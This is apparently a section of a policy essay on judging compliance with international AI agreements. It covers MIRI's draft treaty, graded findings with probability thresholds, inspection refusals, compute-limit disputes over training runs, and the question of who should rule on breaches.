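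The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out the fullest procedure. A government worried by another's conduct notifies that government, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the institute borrowed the idea, allows ten days. If the reply does not settle the matter, the complaining government can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as military strikes on data centres.

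The draft has no grade between violation and no violation, and it gives the Council no standard of proof. It does let inspectors visit a suspected site on "credible information" and a single government take protective action on "credible evidence", so the standard for a visit is worded almost the same as the standard for an air strike. Evidence can be credible without making a breach probable. The suspected run on 50,000 chips might meet the "credible evidence" standard, although the chance of a breach was only about 22 per cent after allowing for doubt about what the chips were doing. The institute wants force to be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and would have the Council review each use of it, but only after the strike.

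The draft treaty allows some doubts to be handled without a compliance finding. If its technical body cannot get enough assurance about how a data centre is using its chips, the operator must switch them off. This works well for declared sites, but it cannot be applied to data centres that inspectors have not found.

The voting rule is a bigger problem. The Council acts by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The institute reversed this default, presumably because neither country would join otherwise. It partly compensates by having the two countries run their own verification and giving them everything the technical body collects. In a dispute between them, each would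 probably rely on its own judgement, as the United States does in its compliance report.

Baker and colleagues have the most useful advice on doubtful evidence. They list responses of increasing severity:

- asking for clarification;
- concentrating inspections on the suspicious site or organisation;
- using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows;
- demanding that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation;
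- imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability.

The last of these is meant to deter a state from committing one large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence should be for each response, but grades could be used to set those standards.

### A scheme with five grades

The table combines the State Department's grades with responses like these. The table is an analogy from arms control and does not appear in any of the AI proposals.

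| Grade | Test | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | At least a 90% chance that the state did the act and that the rule forbids it, taking both doubts together | Public finding; penalties |
| Concern from factual doubt | The rule clearly covers the suspected act, and specific evidence puts the chance that it happened between 20% and 90% | Confidential questions, then a visit |
| Concern from legal doubt | The facts are at least 90% certain, but it is unclear whether the rule covers them | A ruling on what the rule means |
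| Insufficient information | Inspectors cannot make a useful estimate, and nothing specific points to a breach | A list of the missing information |
| Refusal of access | The state had a duty to admit inspectors, the request met the agreement's conditions, and the deadline passed without a valid exemption | Public finding of a violation of the access duty |

The 20 and 90 per cent marks are illustrative. They come from the earlier model of losses from mistakes, changed to assume that inspectors first raise a concern in confidence. An innocent state then loses less, say 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the other losses stay the same, raising a concern is better than silence once the chance of a breach passes about 14 per cent, and a violation finding becomes the best choice at about 88 per cent.

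Inspectors who have had proper access and put the chance of a breach below 20 per cent should write that they found the state in compliance. Otherwise readers could not tell whether the state had complied or the inspectors lacked information, as with Burma. When the facts and the law are both doubtful, the finding should give a separate probability for each. Each probability should appear as a number beside the word used for it, because readers interpret the words alone badly. A separate sentence should state analytic confidence.

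### Three test cases

Based on satellite evidence and chip counts alone, the 50,000-chip run would narrowly qualify as a concern from factual doubt. The estimated chance of a breach is 22 per cent, but it falls to about 18 per cent, below the threshold for that grade, if every value in the analysts' ranges is treated as equally likely. Two competent teams could therefore grade the same evidence differently, which is a good reason to publish the probability as well as the grade. The finding should also name the record that would settle the matter, in this case the operator's log of how efficiently the chips worked.

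The result changes if the agreement has stricter rules. The institute's draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, and even the lowest estimate of the suspected run is 24 times that. But analysts were only 70 per cent sure that the chips were training one model, so they might still grade this as only a concern. The draft also bans keeping more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities. The low estimate of 35,000 chips is about two thousand times that limit. Analysts who were sure that the secret site existed could find a violation without knowing what it had computed.

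#### The state refuses a visit

If the agreement gives inspectors a right to enter the site and the state refuses to let them in, the refusal is a violation, but it does not prove that the run exceeded the cap. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a state that will not cooperate: presume that it is hiding a substantive violation, or define the lack of cooperation as a procedural one. The presumption is risky because innocent states also have secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarizes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare largely because inspections that reveal enough to show compliance can also reveal information that matters to a state's security.

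A refusal is stronger evidence of a breach if innocent states would rarely refuse. Suppose that guilty states would refuse 80 per cent of such requests and innocent ones 40 per cent. A refusal then raises the chance that the run broke the cap from 22 to 36 per cent. If innocent states would refuse only 5 per cent of requests, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Negotiators can influence how often innocent states would refuse. The pass-or-fail checks by a secure computer that Baker and colleagues propose would give an innocent state much less reason to do so. Even 82 per cent would fall short of the test for a violation of the cap, so the right finding would be a violation of the access duty and a continuing concern about the training. The United States graded Russia in much the same way over New START.

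To prevent a blanket exemption like Russia's under New START, an AI agreement should require any state claiming an exemption from inspection to name the facility, the reason and the date when inspectors may return. If the accused state can veto an inspection request, as the United States or China could under the institute's draft, a veto means it has no duty to admit inspectors, so keeping them out can't be graded as a breach.

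#### The state admits the run

In the other variant, the state hands over complete records, which show 0.9 × 10^26 operations for training and 0.2 × 10^26 for generating the training material. It argues that the limit of 10^26 does not cover generating the material. If the agreement is unclear on this point, the right grade is a concern based on legal doubt. Such cases are hard to find in the State Department's public report, but several could arise in the first year of a new AI agreement.

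Careful drafting would prevent some of them. The institute's draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Generating text with a finished model changes no parameters, so under that definition the state would be right and would not have broken a limit of 10^26. For less precise arithmetic, the draft also has inspectors count the operations both as performed and as their equivalent in a standard format, then use the higher figure.

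A duty to give notice reduces the risk that states will train a model and only then argue about whether the rules allowed it. Under the institute's draft, a government must report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. A state that skipped this step would be in violation whether or not the run exceeded the cap. A state that gave notice and had a reasonable reading of the rule should get a ruling and no penalty. If the ruling went against it and it did the same thing again, that would be a violation.

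### Speed, companies and changing definitions

The grades do not depend on an annual timetable, which would be far too slow to stop a 60-day run. If the run ended in February, a report on that calendar year might not appear until 14 months later. Baker and colleagues point out that states could submit declarations for checking every few months or every few days, with costs rising roughly in proportion with frequency. They see little value in saving a few hours if the political discussions take days.

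Suppose analysts notice the run on day 30. Under the institute's timetable, the state would have to reply by day 35 and, if the Council acted at once, admit inspectors by day 36, with 24 days of training left. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council, where most of the delay would probably occur. Inspectors should therefore be able to raise a concern within days, while a violation finding could take longer. A yearly report would still be useful as a public record, especially if it had to list every unresolved case, as Congress requires of the State Department.

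*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a similar mix of speeds at the IAEA. The agency draws conclusions about each state about once a year, after comparing the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources. But it adds new entries to its database of news, scientific papers and other public material twice a day.

Companies do most large-scale AI training, whereas governments carry out nuclear tests. The institute would therefore have each government promise "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits, and to report and halt any such run it discovers. It is still legally unclear whether a government permits something it does not know about. A finding could therefore judge separately whether the company's run exceeded the limit and whether the government knew, should have known, or failed to act once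 notified. A government could not plead ignorance after being notified. Even if it might have secretly ordered the run and blamed the company, inspectors would only have to show that the run continued after notification, not that the government ordered it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an activity spans several countries. The institute gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. It words its ban on certain research so that each government is responsible for the part that takes place on its own territory. Findings about training runs would need to divide responsibility in the same way.

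Technical definitions in an AI agreement will not last as long as those in arms control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) observes that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A limit on perplexity has this problem. Kaplan objected that it ignores reinforcement learning, and Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much that matters. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow about as much progress as the best models made in one. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading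 private models.

A technical body could update the numbers without renegotiating the treaty. In the institute's draft, the body's director could change the compute limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. A 60-day run could then begin under one limit, continue under a second and finish under the first. The fairest rule is to judge a run by the limit in force when it started, and to order a pause if a newly discovered danger requires immediate action. Each finding would also have to identify the version of the definition used.

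With a numerical limit, inspectors can at least revise their confidence in a finding as evidence comes in. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that none of the prohibitions it examined defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. A treaty that also lacked such thresholds would raise legal concerns that no amount of inspection could resolve.

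### When waiting and accusing are both dangerous

Some people who favour an AI agreement fear that a single breach could lead to human extinction. They might argue that officials should never wait until they are 90 per cent sure before speaking up. In the cost model, officials do need less confidence to speak up when silence would do more harm. The table assumes that raising a concern confidentially does a harm of 0.1 to an innocent state and prevents 60 per cent of the harm from a real breach.

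| Harm from a missed breach | Harm from a false charge | Raise a concern above | Find a violation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% | 71% |
| 3 | 9 | 5% | 88% |

Tripling the harm from a missed breach lowers the probability required for a violation finding from 88 to 71 per cent. But a false accusation might end the agreement, and everyone would lose its protection. If that triples the harm from a false accusation too, the threshold returns to 88 per cent. The threshold for raising a concern stays at 5 per cent, so officials should investigate on much weaker evidence than they need to make an accusation.

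The size of the catastrophe does not always affect how a missed breach compares with a false charge. Suppose a missed breach would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a false charge that wrecked the agreement would add 30. The false charge is three times as bad whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone. The comparison depends on how much each mistake adds to the risk, and nobody has good estimates of that. If one secret training run would very probably cause the catastrophe and the agreement could survive a mistaken charge, the standard of evidence for a charge should be far lower.

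A false charge could well damage the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that complies but loses its reputation anyway has less reason to keep complying. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. The other members would have little time to persuade a wrongly accused state to stay.

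Pausing the suspected activity during an investigation avoids some of the dilemma because a pause is reversible. But it is expensive for an honest operator and does nothing about undeclared sites. Officials may have weak suspicions about several such sites at once. If five suspected sites each have an independent 22 per cent chance of being in breach, the chance that at least one is in breach is about 71 per cent. That would justify urgent inspections of all five, but not a charge over any one of them. If the five estimates share an error, such as an exaggerated chip count, the 71 per cent figure is too high.

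### Who should judge

Each state could judge breaches for itself, as the United States does now. A state that judges alone can act quickly, use secret intelligence and proceed without permission. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the parties to two-country treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. The difference may reflect the number of members more than whose judgements are better. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that two-country agreements can avoid gridlock but may collapse when relations break down, as happened after Russia invaded Ukraine.

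Relying on national judgement serves most countries badly, because few have the satellites, informants and AI specialists to check an accusation by the United States or China. The institute's draft guarantees the technical body's full information only to those two. Public sources would help a little. Krawec proposes an AI version of the IAEA's database, with chip shipments, company announcements and research papers, which independent researchers could build without any government's consent. It might help a small state confirm that a data centre exists, but not determine how efficiently its chips ran.

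A joint technical body that reported only facts would give every member the same facts to start from. *Governing dual-use technologies* says the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of formal verification allowed non-compliance, and AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which concerns agreements on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, contains a proposal that shows how such a body could limit false charges. If one state accused another of causing a drought, the auditors would first check whether the accused had exceeded its measured limit. If it had not, the charge would have no basis under the agreement, whatever had happened to the weather. By analogy, an AI body would report chips, hours and operations, but would not judge whether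 the resulting model was dangerous.

That works less well for limits on capability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that other experts could check, such as measurements of neutrons from a missile's warheads, and that there is no equally accepted way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Even a count of operations depends on judgements, such as the utilisation assumed in the 50,000-chip example, so the body would have to publish its assumptions and the full range of results. It would also find it hard to hire people who can make such judgements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

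A body with the power to rule on compliance would go further. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, wants one that can audit and certify compliance, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. With a single ruling, small states would not have to choose between rival American and Chinese findings, and the ruling could settle what a disputed rule means. But powerful states may refuse to join a body that can rule against them, or insist on a veto, as the institute expects in its draft. Even if no state had a veto, the body could find a violation and have nobody willing to enforce its ruling.

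The most workable arrangement would probably divide the job. The technical body would report the facts, the probabilities and any refusal of access. A small legal panel would rule on what the agreement means, without deciding who had broken it. Governments would then make their own findings of violation, and each would have to explain any departure from the technical report. Governments would sometimes disagree, but they would be judging the same published facts.

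Inspectors should be able to act without a government first making an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically not requested special inspections of violators with a powerful protector, and they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. Honest operators would set off most alarms, so inspectors should go to the site without a public announcement. The trigger should also work when the suspected site belongs to the United States or China, so neither country could have a vote on inspections of itself.
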